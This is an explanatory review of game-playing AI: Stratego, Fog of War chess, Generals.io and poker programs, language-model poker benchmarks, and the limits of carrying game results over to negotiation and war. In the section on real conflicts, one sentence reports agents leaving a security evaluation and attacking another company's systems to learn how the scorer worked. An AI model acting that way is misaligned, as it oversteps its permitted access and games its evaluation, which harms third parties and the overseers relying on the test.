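In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. The match lasted three weeks, so he had time to prepare between games, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt. He received $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. In August, visitors to the world championship played another 40 games against Ataraxos.

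A later version of the paper adds four 50-game series of Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. In the first three, Ataraxos played without search because its belief network was still in training. The opponents ranked first, third and fourth in the world.

| Match | Ataraxos's wins–losses–draws | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niemeijer | 15–1–4 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
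| Championship visitors | 38–2–0 | 95% | 83% to 99% |
| Barrage without search: Axel Hangg | 29–17–4 | 62% | 48% to 74% |
| Barrage without search: Sébastien Crot | 36–12–2 | 74% | 60% to 84% |
| Barrage without search: Niemeijer | 26–21–3 | 55% | 41% to 68% |
| Barrage with search: Niemeijer | 31–14–5 | 67% | 53% to 78% |

(The intervals here and below are not the papers' own. They come from applying Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, to the scores, with a draw counted as half a win.)

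The main match is convincing even though it was short. Ataraxos won 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn, a result two equal players would produce less than once in 3,800 matches. The Barrage results are closer. Without search, Ataraxos may have been no better than Niemeijer. Sokota and colleagues write that it did substantially better with search, but the gain of 12 percentage points is only about 1.3 standard errors. The second series was a harder test, though, because Niemeijer had already played 50 games against a program that arranged its pieces the same way.

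Players said that Ataraxos's pieces were unusually hard to identify from their movements. They also said that the program took arrogant gambles and seemed "preternaturally lucky".

### Obscuro: search without common knowledge

Obscuro, the program for Fog of War chess, does almost all its computation during the game. It keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations. The list is usually too long to analyse in full, so the program samples a few hundred positions and adds them to the tree saved from its previous move. Until its time runs out, it alternates between approximating an equilibrium of the current tree with a variant of CFR and extending the tree along the lines the players are likely to follow.

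Obscuro keeps the tree small by following the chain of common knowledge for only a few steps. It drops a position once it can infer that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. The position could still matter through longer chains of reasoning, so dropping it can make the strategy worse. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that the method lacks the safety guarantee of the subgame solving in Libratus. They argue that it usually helps in practice because the strategy it replaces, left over from the previous move, is only rough.

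Obscuro uses Stockfish, a leading program for ordinary chess, to evaluate each position at the edge of its search tree as if both players could see the whole board. This ignores the value of hidden information beyond that point, but Stockfish's knowledge of chess still helps a lot. Obscuro scored 81.9% against a version that used only a simple count of pieces and visible squares.

Obscuro bluffs. In one position it captured a defended pawn with an unprotected bishop, because the opponent couldn't see whether a queen was guarding the bishop. It also takes risks that sometimes lose quickly. If White opens with the c-pawn and Black replies with the d-pawn, White can move the queen to a4 and attack the black king unseen. Obscuro occasionally loses this way even when playing itself. According to Zhang and Sandholm, such losses are probably part of optimal play, since some gambles have to fail.

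After each search, Obscuro keeps only the one to three most likely moves. It scored 70.2% against a version without most of these restrictions. As with rounding in the poker programs, a test against an opponent that doesn't adapt can't show whether the restrictions made Obscuro easier to exploit.

Obscuro first played people rated between 1450 and 2006 on the website chess.com. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 of 117 games because of disconnections, early departures or opponents clearly losing on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100, and would still have scored 83% if it had lost all 17. It then played the top-ranked player, rated 2318, and won 16 games to 4 (95% interval 58% to 92%). Each player had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. The games took place over two days, so the human had one night to analyse the first ten.

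### Plain self-play in Generals.io

Generals.io is played on a grid. Each player's territory produces soldiers, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Players see only their own cells and the neighbouring ones, though a public scoreboard shows each player's total land and army. Both sides move at the same time, twice a second.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play two-player Generals.io with PPO, a general-purpose learning algorithm. The program plays against its current self, receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. PPO limits how far each update can move the strategy, and a bonus for randomness keeps play varied. The program doesn't search or keep a list of possible hidden states, but one part of its network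 seems to track where the enemy general might be. After first contact with the enemy, that part focused on or next to the correct three-by-three block of cells 79% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing.

An untrained program would almost never find the enemy general by chance, so training started with the generals a few cells apart and gradually moved them farther apart. The final program used a running average of the network's parameters instead of the latest ones. The researchers suggest that the average retains responses to opponents that the latest network no longer faces. CFR averages strategies for a related reason, but averaging network parameters offers no comparable guarantee.

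Straka and colleagues cite a study in which well-tuned general-purpose algorithms did as well as specialised ones based on game theory, or better, in benchmark games where exploitability could be measured. Researchers had long assumed that the specialised algorithms would clearly win at hidden-information games, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*. The study is indirect evidence for this program, since Generals.io is much larger than the benchmark games.

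From April to June 2026, the program played on the public ladder under two accounts, with the same parameters throughout. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. Straka and colleagues recomputed the ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the period under six different settings, and the program came first in each.

Its records against the two strongest humans extend to September. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67 (95% interval for its win rate 68% to 79%). It beat shimatetsu by 32 to 18 (50% to 76%), but this result is much weaker. The published p-value of 0.032 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.065, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. During the original two months the score was 25 to 17, and a program no better than shimatetsu would do at least that well about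 one time in seven. The program then won seven of eight later games, which lowered the one-sided p-value to 0.032. Extending the record afterwards also makes that p-value hard to interpret.

Some of the program's advantage may also come from speed. It needed about 32 milliseconds to choose a move and could act on every half-second turn without tiring.

### What "superhuman" means in these papers

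Zhang and Sandholm call Obscuro superhuman because it beat the top-ranked player by a statistically significant margin. Sokota and colleagues call Ataraxos "vastly superhuman" because it beat Niemeijer by a margin they describe as unprecedented at the highest level. Straka and colleagues define the term most explicitly. Their program led every official standing and every recomputed rating, was ahead of human opponents in every rating band, and beat each of the two strongest humans. All these definitions are based on win rate, so a program could meet any of them and still be as exploitable as KataGo.

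The poker matches provide a useful comparison:

| Program | Main human opponents | Amount of play | Pay or prizes | Chance to study the program | Exploitability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | 44,852 hands | C$8,750 for the top three | Up to 3,000 hands each in four weeks | LBR found no weakness |
| Libratus | Four specialists | 120,000 hands | $200,000 | Twenty days together, with nightly repairs to the program | None published |
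| Ataraxos | Niemeijer | 20 games, plus 100 of Barrage | $1,000 plus a bonus per win or draw in the 20 games | Three weeks, against a fixed program | None |
| Obscuro | Top-ranked player | 20 games | None stated | One night | Only within its own search tree |
| Generals.io program | 173 ladder accounts, including some bots | 1,147 games | Ladder rank | Public replays of every game | None |

Niemeijer's 20 games are about as strong statistical evidence as Libratus's 120,000 hands, because the result was so lopsided and a single hand of poker depends so much on luck. They were a less thorough search for the program's weaknesses, since Niemeijer had only 20 games in which to form and test ideas, while Libratus's opponents each played 30,000 hands and pooled their notes. The Stratego match was stricter in one respect, because Ataraxos was not repaired overnight as Libratus was. Mithraaaa had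 the most practice, with 256 games against a program whose parameters did not change, but had no prize money at stake.

### Exploitability when a program learns during play

Zhang and Sandholm report that, in the trees Obscuro builds, the players could typically gain about half a pawn by deviating from its strategies. Like the error within a poker abstraction, this figure is weak evidence of how exploitable the program is in the full game.

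Kubicek and colleagues measured exploitability exactly, but only in small games. Their programs keep training during play, starting from the current situation, whereas Ataraxos makes a single update per move. If a program assumes its opponent has followed the original strategy, this training carries the same risk as unsafe subgame solving.

One remedy is a version of safe subgame solving. Another is to keep the original strategy as a fixed reference. If that strategy has exploitability ε, the paper proves that retraining on the whole game gives a strategy with exploitability of at most

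ε + R√(4ε/η)

where R is the largest possible payoff and η is the weight of the penalty. The bound is loose. With ε = 0.02, η = 0.2 and R = 1, it allows an exploitability of 0.65. It also doesn't cover a program that retrains separately in each situation it reaches.

The researchers tested these methods on a small version of Battleship and two small card games. Every method, including Ataraxos's single update, made weak starting strategies less exploitable. But with the strongest starting strategies, the safe method slightly increased exploitability in both card games, probably because of noise and too little training time.

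In larger games they could measure only head-to-head results. A program that learned during play won more than 80% of Battleship games against one that did not, while Ataraxos's method brought only marginal gains. The theoretically unsafe method often did better than the safe one in these matches.

DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so nobody can test the program further. But the code for Ataraxos and the Generals.io program is public, and other researchers could use it as a starting point for training attackers like those that beat KataGo.

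## Language models at the poker table

The programs described so far were designed or trained for particular games. Language models such as GPT and Claude learn mostly from text, which includes poker books, forum discussions and strategy analysis, but nobody built them to play poker. In 2026, several groups measured how well they play it. The most precise test has each model play against a game-solving program, GTO Wizard AI, instead of human professionals, and scores the model by how much it loses.

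### A commercial program as the yardstick

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, introduced a public service for testing any program against GTO Wizard AI at heads-up no-limit hold'em. They work for GTO Wizard, which sells poker training software built around the same program and so has a commercial interest in the program looking strong. "GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play.

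Like DeepStack, GTO Wizard AI uses deep learning to compute its strategy during play. It trained by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself. In 2022, it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands, a margin too large to be luck. Provost and colleagues describe its exploitability as close to zero but give no measurement, and the win over Slumbot doesn't provide one.

Each model played 5,000 hands with stacks of 200 big blinds and no calculator or other tools. At every decision, it received a text description of the hand and had to return an action and a sentence or two of reasoning. The scores use AIVAT, the luck-removing method from the DeepStack study, which cut the standard deviation to about a third of what it would otherwise have been. Without AIVAT, the test would have needed ten times as many hands, and GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915.

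The table converts the results to mbb/hand.

| Player | Adjusted win rate | Standard error | Win rate in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 | 30 | −263 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −178 | 37 | +291 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −182 | 39 | −222 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | 44 | +209 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −223 | 51 | −125 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −301 | 39 | −447 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 | 23 | −304 |
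| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −392 | 49 | −247 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 | 64 | −532 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −575 | 69 | −549 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 | 77 | −857 |
| GPT-4o | −609 | 76 | −587 |
| Always folds | −646 | 17 | −631 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −1,079 | 91 | −1,591 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 | 131 | −1,731 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −1,897 | 153 | −1,902 |
| Always checks or calls | −2,410 | 134 | −2,693 |
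| Acts at random | −2,849 | 151 | −3,017 |
| Always goes all-in | −3,806 | 22 | −3,324 |

(The player who always folds loses less than the usual 750 mbb/hand, presumably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first.)

GPT-4 did much worse than folding every hand, while GPT-5.3, less than three years newer, lost 160 mbb/hand. The order of the top five is uncertain because the gap between first and fifth is about one standard error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished ahead in chips, as the last column shows, so without the luck correction the leaderboard would have shown two language models beating the reference program.

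The benchmark has no human score. The specialists lost to Libratus by 147 mbb/hand, which is close to GPT-5.3's loss on the benchmark, but they and GPT-5.3 played different opponents.

### Misread cards and revealing bets

In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two cards shared a suit. In one hand it held the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades, written Qd9s, and called them "Q9s", which is poker shorthand for a queen and a nine of the same suit. In all five published examples of this error, from GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the second card is a spade. The models may be confusing the "s" for spades with the "s" for suited. Provost and colleagues don't suggest this cause, but if it is right, writing the cards differently might prevent many of the errors without improving the models' poker strategy.

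Other mistakes are harder to explain by notation. GPT-4 once concluded that the shared cards contained five fives, when they were a two, a six and three fives. Gemini 3 Pro misread a five as a second queen.

GPT-5.3 also bets in a way that reveals its cards. When the opponent raises before the flop, the model re-raises only with its very best hands and calls with almost all the others. An opponent who notices this can fold all but strong hands to the re-raise. Provost and colleagues found that language models rarely randomise and seem to choose an action for each hand separately, without considering the range of hands they might hold. They therefore expect the models to be highly exploitable.

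The benchmark can't confirm this, as Provost and colleagues acknowledge. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so it doesn't punish a player for bluffing too often. The same is true of the equilibrium caller in the clairvoyance game, the small bluffing game worked by hand earlier.

### Adding a library of poker rules

Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, tested whether language models play better with expert advice for each situation. Experienced players among the researchers wrote a library of rules, and ordinary code selects the relevant ones:

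1. The code classifies the situation by the player's hand, the shared cards, the betting so far and the size of the stacks relative to the pot. It distinguishes 23 classes of hand and about 60 betting patterns.
2. It gives the hand an attack budget for betting and a defence budget for calling, then subtracts a cost for each earlier bet. Larger bets cost more.
3. It lists the actions that the remaining budgets allow and adds the advice that applies to the situation.
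4. The language model chooses from the list, and the code checks that the choice is legal.

For example, suppose a player has paired the highest shared card and holds the best possible side card. In a pot with one raise before the flop, this hand starts with an attack budget of 3 and a defence budget of 4. If the shared cards contain a pair, both budgets fall by 0.5. If four shared cards have the same suit and the player has none of that suit, the advice is to check and perhaps call one small bet.

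Li and colleagues call the method "solver-free" because no solver runs during play. But the people who wrote the library had studied solver output, and they used their knowledge of equilibrium play to set how often its pre-flop tables recommend each action. Much of the advice therefore comes indirectly from game-solving programs.

Li and colleagues tested each new combination over at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. Results are in mbb/hand.

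| Player | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −57 ± 21 | −132 ± 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −80 ± 29 | −204 ± 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −87 ± 64 | −170 ± 28 |
| No language model | −132 ± 19 | – |
| Slumbot | – | −194 ± 41 |

The results table in *PokerSkill* defines ± as one standard error, although an appendix calls the paper's intervals 95% intervals. If the table is right, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are each about 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the library helped. The improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 is only 1.2 standard errors.

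Playing without a language model, the library took the first action on its list and did as well as GPT-5.5 alone. GPT-5.5 with the library beat both by 75 mbb/hand. The two Claude models, also using the library, beat the library alone by 52 and 45 mbb/hand, but luck could explain those margins. Only the GPT-5.5 result, then, clearly shows that a model's judgement adds something to the library's rules, and that gap might be smaller if the library alone had a better way of choosing than taking the first action.

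GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb/hand when it had to read the situation, recall the theory and choose an action unaided. It lost 57 mbb/hand as part of a system that includes the knowledge of human experts. Crediting the second result entirely to the model would overstate its own skill, but the first is a very poor guide to how well people could play with GPT-5.5's help. The library is public and can be used without retraining the model.

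Writing a program is another way for a model to use tools. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to write poker programs, which then played each other at six-player tables. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best. In principle, a model that programs well could write its own CFR solver, and its tendency to misread cards during play would no longer matter.

### Why losing less than Slumbot doesn't mean playing better

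Li and colleagues write that all three models with the library outperform Slumbot because they lose less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot does, though they acknowledge that this comparison is indirect. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.3 without the library would also outperform Slumbot, even though it misread cards.

The evidence of an improvement over Slumbot is strongest for GPT-5.5 with the library, which lost 137 mbb/hand less, a difference of about three standard errors. The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors for Claude Opus 4.7 with the library and for the library alone. The programs may also have faced different versions of GTO Wizard AI, since Slumbot played in 2022 and the others in 2026. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* has a column for the version each program faced, which suggests that the company updates the AI.

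Even exact scores against an unchanged opponent would not be enough to determine which program is stronger or harder to exploit. For example, imagine that two programs take turns as bettor and caller in the clairvoyance game. The reference program plays the equilibrium strategy in both roles.

- Program A bluffs with every losing hand, always bets its winners and calls half of all bets.
- Program B checks one winning hand in ten by mistake, makes one bluff for every two winning bets, and calls three-quarters of all bets.

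The table shows each program's average winnings in chips over two hands, one in each role.

| Opponent | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 0 | −0.025 |
| The other program | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Its own best response | −0.25 | −0.15 |

Program A does better against the reference program, which doesn't exploit A's bluffing. Program B loses a little to the reference program because it sometimes checks a winning hand. But B beats A when they play each other, because B calls more often and catches more of A's bluffs, and B is also less exploitable. Ranking the programs by their losses to the reference program would therefore put the weaker one first.

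The PokerSkill library without a language model is an example of the same problem. It lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did, but it always takes the first action on its list. An attacker with the public code can therefore work out what it would do with every possible hand, which is the information LBR uses. Slumbot's 2016 version was also badly exploitable, so either program could lose more against its strongest possible opponent. Li and colleagues did not run an attack that would show which.

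Attacking a language model this way would be expensive. GPT-5.5 costs about $0.30 per hand. Even at 10 cents per answer, getting one answer for each of the 70,000 probabilities that LBR may look up before a decision would cost $7,000. A single answer also doesn't reveal how often the model would choose each action. An attacker might save money by training a cheap imitation of the model and attacking that.

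### Contests between language models

Other tests have language models play each other. Kaggle Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, added heads-up poker in February 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced a three-day broadcast with professionals as commentators, including Doug Polk, who had helped beat Claudico in 2015.

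*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest among ten models, with 20,000 hands for each pair and 900,000 in total. Like the matches in Pittsburgh, it used duplicate dealing. The models couldn't use tools and played in blocks of 100 hands. They could read the full history of the block and saw the opponent's cards after every hand, even if someone had folded. The instructions told them to play close to equilibrium unless they saw a weakness to exploit. A model that always re-raises with the same few hands is therefore at greater risk of being exploited here than against GTO Wizard AI, although its opponent has only 100 hands to find the weakness.

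Game Arena has since tested newer models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists poker Elo ratings that include GPT-6 Astra at 439, GPT-5.5 at 412, Claude Fable 5.1 at 379 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 377. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. GPT-6 Astra's 27-point lead over GPT-5.5 corresponds to scoring about 54% against it. The GTO Wizard and PokerSkill papers predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the best scores they report probably understate what current models can do.

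The ratings measure how the models perform against each other, but not how any of them would do against a solver or a professional. They also don't reflect the size of each win, because Plomecka and colleagues count a whole block of hands as one win, draw or loss. A model that won nine blocks by 1 big blind each and lost the tenth by 50 would score 90% while losing 41 big blinds overall.

The evidence from several smaller contests is weaker. OpenAI's o3 won PokerBattle, a five-day tournament of nine models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put its length at about 3,800 hands per model. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), six models played 5,000 hands, divided among ten tables. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 318 mbb/hand, and Grok 4.1 Fast was second with 279. But Gemini's results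 had a standard deviation of 424 mbb/hand across tables, so its average has a standard error of about 134. Its lead of 39 is far too small to show which model was better.

### One hundred hands against Slumbot

*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (Xia, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models against Slumbot, for only 100 hands each. Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards, had the best result in the column headed "vs. Slumbot", at +2.785 big blinds per hand. GPT-5 had +0.120. But Qwen3-1.7B has −3.520 in the column headed "Avg. Return", and the paper defines neither column. The "vs. Slumbot" column may compare a model's winnings with what Slumbot would have won from the same cards, in which case a model could lose chips and still have a positive score.

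A true win rate of +2.785 big blinds per hand (2,785 mbb/hand) would be 14 times GTO Wizard AI's margin over Slumbot. A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows how little 100 hands can establish. DeepStack's raw results had a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand. If the spread here were the same, the standard error over 100 hands would be 24/√100, or 2.4 big blinds per hand. The 95% interval around +2.785 would run from about −1.9 to +7.5, which includes both breaking even and the result of folding every hand.

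Choosing the best of nine scores makes a lucky result more likely. If all nine models had exactly matched Slumbot, the highest score would still have averaged about +3.6 big blinds per hand, more than Qwen3-1.7B's. (If the column does compare results from the same cards, some of the luck cancels out and these figures are too high, but the paper doesn't give enough information to correct them.)

Some scores also don't reflect the models' own decisions, because the researchers' software checked or called whenever it couldn't find an action in a model's answer. This happened in 125 of the 232 decisions by another model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, so its score mostly measures a rule that lost 2,410 mbb/hand to GTO Wizard AI.

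Comparing a model with Slumbot by counting chips would take a much longer match. If results varied as much as DeepStack's did, the match would need about 120,000 hands for an 80% chance of detecting an edge as large as GTO Wizard AI's 194 mbb/hand.

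## From a match result to a claim about AI in dealings with people

People who cite these contests usually care about something beyond the game, such as whether an AI system could outmanoeuvre people in a negotiation, a market or a war. A result's relevance to such questions depends partly on the conditions of play, which varied widely. The table excludes the language models tested in 2026 because none of their tests included human opponents.

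| Program | Game | Human opponents | Time to adapt | Did the program change? | Handling of luck | Worst-case loss in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2008 | Two-player limit hold'em | Seven professionals | Six matches | Switched between five strategies | Duplicate dealing | Computed exactly in 2011 |
| Claudico | Two-player no-limit hold'em | Four specialists | Two weeks, as a team | Yes, during the match | Duplicate dealing | Not measured |
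| DeepStack | Two-player no-limit hold'em | 33 professionals, mostly not specialists | Up to four weeks, separately | No changes reported | AIVAT | LBR found no weakness |
| Libratus | Two-player no-limit hold'em | Four specialists | Twenty days, as a team | Yes, overnight | Duplicate dealing | Not measured |
| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit hold'em | 13 professionals, five at a time | 12 days, separately | No changes reported | AIVAT | Not measured |
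| Cicero | Seven-player Diplomacy with messages | League players who didn't know | 40 games | Unclear | No correction | Not measured |
| KataGo | Go | Top professionals, with a handicap | Public since 2019 | Between versions | No chance in the rules | Trained attackers won most games |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | Four-time world champion | Three weeks | No | No correction | Not measured |
| Obscuro | Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | One night | No changes reported | No correction | Not measured |
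| Generals.io program | Generals.io | 173 ladder accounts, some of them bots | Two months of public games | No | Ratings recomputed six ways | Not measured |

Polaris and KataGo are the only programs in the table with a large measured loss in the full game, and both had done well against professionals. Two cases can't show how common this combination is, but they are a reason not to assume that a program's loss is small when nobody has measured it.

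### From a score to a general claim

A score supports the claim that a program beat certain professionals if luck can't explain the margin and the analysts didn't choose their method after seeing the results. Most of the victories in the table meet this standard or come close.

To conclude that the program is robust against people in general, one also has to assume that these professionals searched for weaknesses about as well as anyone else would. One failed search is weak evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose every team of specialists has the same chance of finding a winning strategy against a program in twenty days. Libratus's four opponents pooled their notes, so they count as one team that failed. If the chance of success were 90%, a single team would still fail 10% of the time, so one failure can't rule out a 90% chance at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the chance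 is below 10% would take 29 independent teams, all failing.

The calculation ignores how Libratus works, and its use of safe subgame solving gives reason to expect fewer weaknesses. The case that Libratus is robust therefore rests at least as much on its design as on the match. The conclusion also depends on which people are meant, since KataGo lost to an amateur who had studied an attack found by a computer.

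The last step is to infer capability in adversarial settings generally from robustness in a game. Anyone making this inference has to assume that the setting resembles the game and specify what is supposed to carry over. Libratus can't do anything except play two-player hold'em, so only its methods could be useful elsewhere, and a poker match tests those methods in one game. A language model, however, can both play poker and negotiate a contract. Its poker results might indicate how well it negotiates, but testing its negotiating directly would be simpler.

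### What makes a comparison fair

Psychologists have long had to compare minds that can't take the same test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends borrowing their distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when tested). For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they have the knowledge and lack only the motor control to act on it.

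Firestone gives three ways to make a comparison fairer: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on humans, or give each a task suited to it. In one experiment, people saw strange patterns that an image classifier had confidently given labels such as "crossword puzzle". When they had to choose from the classifier's own labels, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict. The classifier gave some of its apparently absurd answers because it could not answer "none of these".

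The distinction between performance and competence also helps explain failures in games. GPT-5.3's misreading of "Qd9s" may be a performance failure, since clearer notation might prevent it. KataGo's trouble with rings looks more like missing competence, because the attacker still won most games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models more generally.

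Firestone deals mainly with failures, but success can also mislead, because a machine may match people for entirely different reasons. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks's point that people infer competence from performance. A person who plays Go at the highest level could also play on a board of another size or play passable chess, so spectators expect the same of a program, and they are usually wrong.

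Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a contest can be unequal: what each side perceives, what actions it can take, its experience, the knowledge it received from others, its computing power, its emotions and fatigue, and its common sense. Libratus, for example, had a supercomputer and never got tired, while its opponents lacked their usual statistics software.

OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, played the public for four days in 2019 and won 99.4% of its competitive games, but one human team beat it ten times in a row. A program that lost 0.6% of its games at random would almost never lose ten in a row to the same team, so that team had probably found a way to beat OpenAI Five that the average win rate doesn't show.

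Perfect equality between the players isn't a sensible goal. Canaan and colleagues point out that if the human may use every tool the program has, both sides could play moves chosen by the same algorithm. They conclude that a completely fair contest would require an artificial system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. They also note that an advantage that looks unfair in a game, such as very fast reactions, may be what a practical application needs.

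The right match conditions therefore depend on the claim being tested. A researcher who wants to know whether a program thinks like a person should make conditions as equal as possible for both sides. An evaluator who wants to know what the program could win from people should let it keep its speed and computing power, and give the people the software, colleagues and time they would have in real life. By this second standard, the Libratus match was too hard on the humans.

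Human performance needs to be measured as carefully as the machine's. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) proposes standards for doing this. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. A label such as "professional" can also inflate the human standard. Some of DeepStack's professional opponents, for example, lost more than they would have by folding every hand.

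### The case for transfer

Brown and Sandholm argue that hidden information is everywhere in real strategic dealings, including business strategy, negotiation, pricing, finance, cybersecurity and military applications. Their techniques use no human data or expert knowledge of poker, so in principle they apply to any game that someone can describe to the computer. There is some evidence for this within games. Obscuro, for instance, uses a variant of CFR to play Fog of War chess, though without the safety guarantee.

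Sandholm has also founded companies to apply such research. Kim and Sandholm list three: Strategic Machine, Strategy Robot and Optimized Markets. Quartz reports that Optimized Markets applies the lab's research to selling advertising campaigns. Strategy Robot, founded in early 2018, works for the military. That August it received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*. Sandholm declined to discuss details but said the company's technology could handle simulations of decisions such as where to place military units. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, also lists an Air Force contract from December 2020, worth up to $2,699,987. Facebook, however, announced that nobody would apply the poker-specific part of Pluribus's code to defence.

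According to the contract-listing service Sweetspot (2026), the Pentagon invited proposals in May 2026 for an engine that computes approximate equilibria for war planning. The engine must show "dominant performance over expert human planners". What appears to be the same notice, on G2Xchange, gives a reasonable argument for game-solving methods. Ordinary machine learning needs large sets of labelled data, which do not exist for future wars, but a game-solving program can generate its own experience through self-play.

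These contracts show that military buyers find the idea plausible, but not that it works. There appear to be no published results from actual use, though secrecy could explain that, so their absence isn't strong evidence of failure either. If a contractor does beat expert planners in a simulation, the result will have the same limits as a poker match, and its value will also depend on whether the simulation is accurate.

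### How real conflicts differ from poker

Neil Burch, who helped solve limit hold'em, told Card Player in 2015 that games make good example problems because their rules are well described and scoring is easy. Burch also expected the techniques to be useful elsewhere. But real conflicts often lack clear rules and easy scoring.

A match has an agreed set of rules. A poker program knows every legal action, and the cards determine who has won. Air Combat Command describes a 2026 US Air Force war game that used AI to speed up analysis but kept human judgment central to deciding what each move had achieved. A match also assumes that contestants stay within the rules, which an AI agent may not do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents left a security evaluation and attacked another company's systems, mainly to learn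 how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Payoffs are also uncertain outside games, and they carry over from one encounter to the next. In the poker matches, both players began every hand with full stacks, so a failed bluff lost only the chips in that hand. A diplomat or a company caught bluffing may suffer the consequences for years.

The clairvoyance game shows what this can do to an equilibrium strategy. With a pot of 1 and a bet of 1, the bettor bluffs with half the losing hands and earns at least 0.75 chips per hand. Now suppose that being caught bluffing also damages the bettor's reputation, a loss worth another chip, and that the program's payoffs omit this. The program still plays an exact equilibrium strategy for the game without that loss. Against a caller who always calls, it wins 2 chips on the half of its hands that are winners but loses 2 on the quarter that are bluffs, so it averages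 only 0.5. A program with the right payoffs would bluff with a third of its losing hands and earn at least 0.67.

Most real disputes aren't zero-sum either. Fortune (2019) suggested that poker is closer to most real decisions than chess or Go, but noted that many situations in life are not winner-take-all. Suppose two sides in a dispute can each settle or hold out. Each gets 3 if both settle and 1 if both hold out. If only one settles, that side gets 0 and the other gets 2. A program that treats the dispute as zero-sum chooses as if the other side will do whatever hurts the program most, so it holds out, which guarantees it at least 1. Two such programs get 1 each, but would get 3 each if both settled.

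The worst-case guarantee still holds in this example, but it only ensures that neither program gets less than 1. Both sides settling is also an equilibrium, because a side that switched to holding out would get 2 instead of 3. But settling makes sense only for a side that expects the other to settle too, and a worst-case calculation gives no reason to expect that. Diplomacy programs had a similar problem when they faced players with different habits.

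Research sponsors know about these gaps. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme to extend game-solving methods to military decisions. It listed problems the methods still had to handle, including several interacting agents, deception, continuously varying resources and learning from past rounds. Poker programs already deal with some of these, but their guarantees don't cover others.

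The differences matter less for some applications than for others. An auction with fixed rules and sealed bids is fairly similar to poker, though bidders may collude, while a peace negotiation is very different.

### Security contests between AI agents and human teams

In computer security contests called capture-the-flag competitions, each challenge hides a piece of text, the flag, which a team can obtain only by breaking a code or finding a flaw in a program. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two such contests from March 2025 in which autonomous AI agents competed against people. Their organisation, Palisade Research, ran the AI side with Hack The Box, a company that sells security training.

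The first contest offered 20 challenges over 48 hours and a prize pool of $7,500. To make it easy for AI teams to enter, the organisers chose only cryptography and reverse-engineering tasks that a team could solve on its own computer. They set the difficulty so that one of Palisade's agents would solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20. The developers of one had worked on it for about 500 hours and the developer of another for 17, but the test was too easy to tell them apart except by speed.

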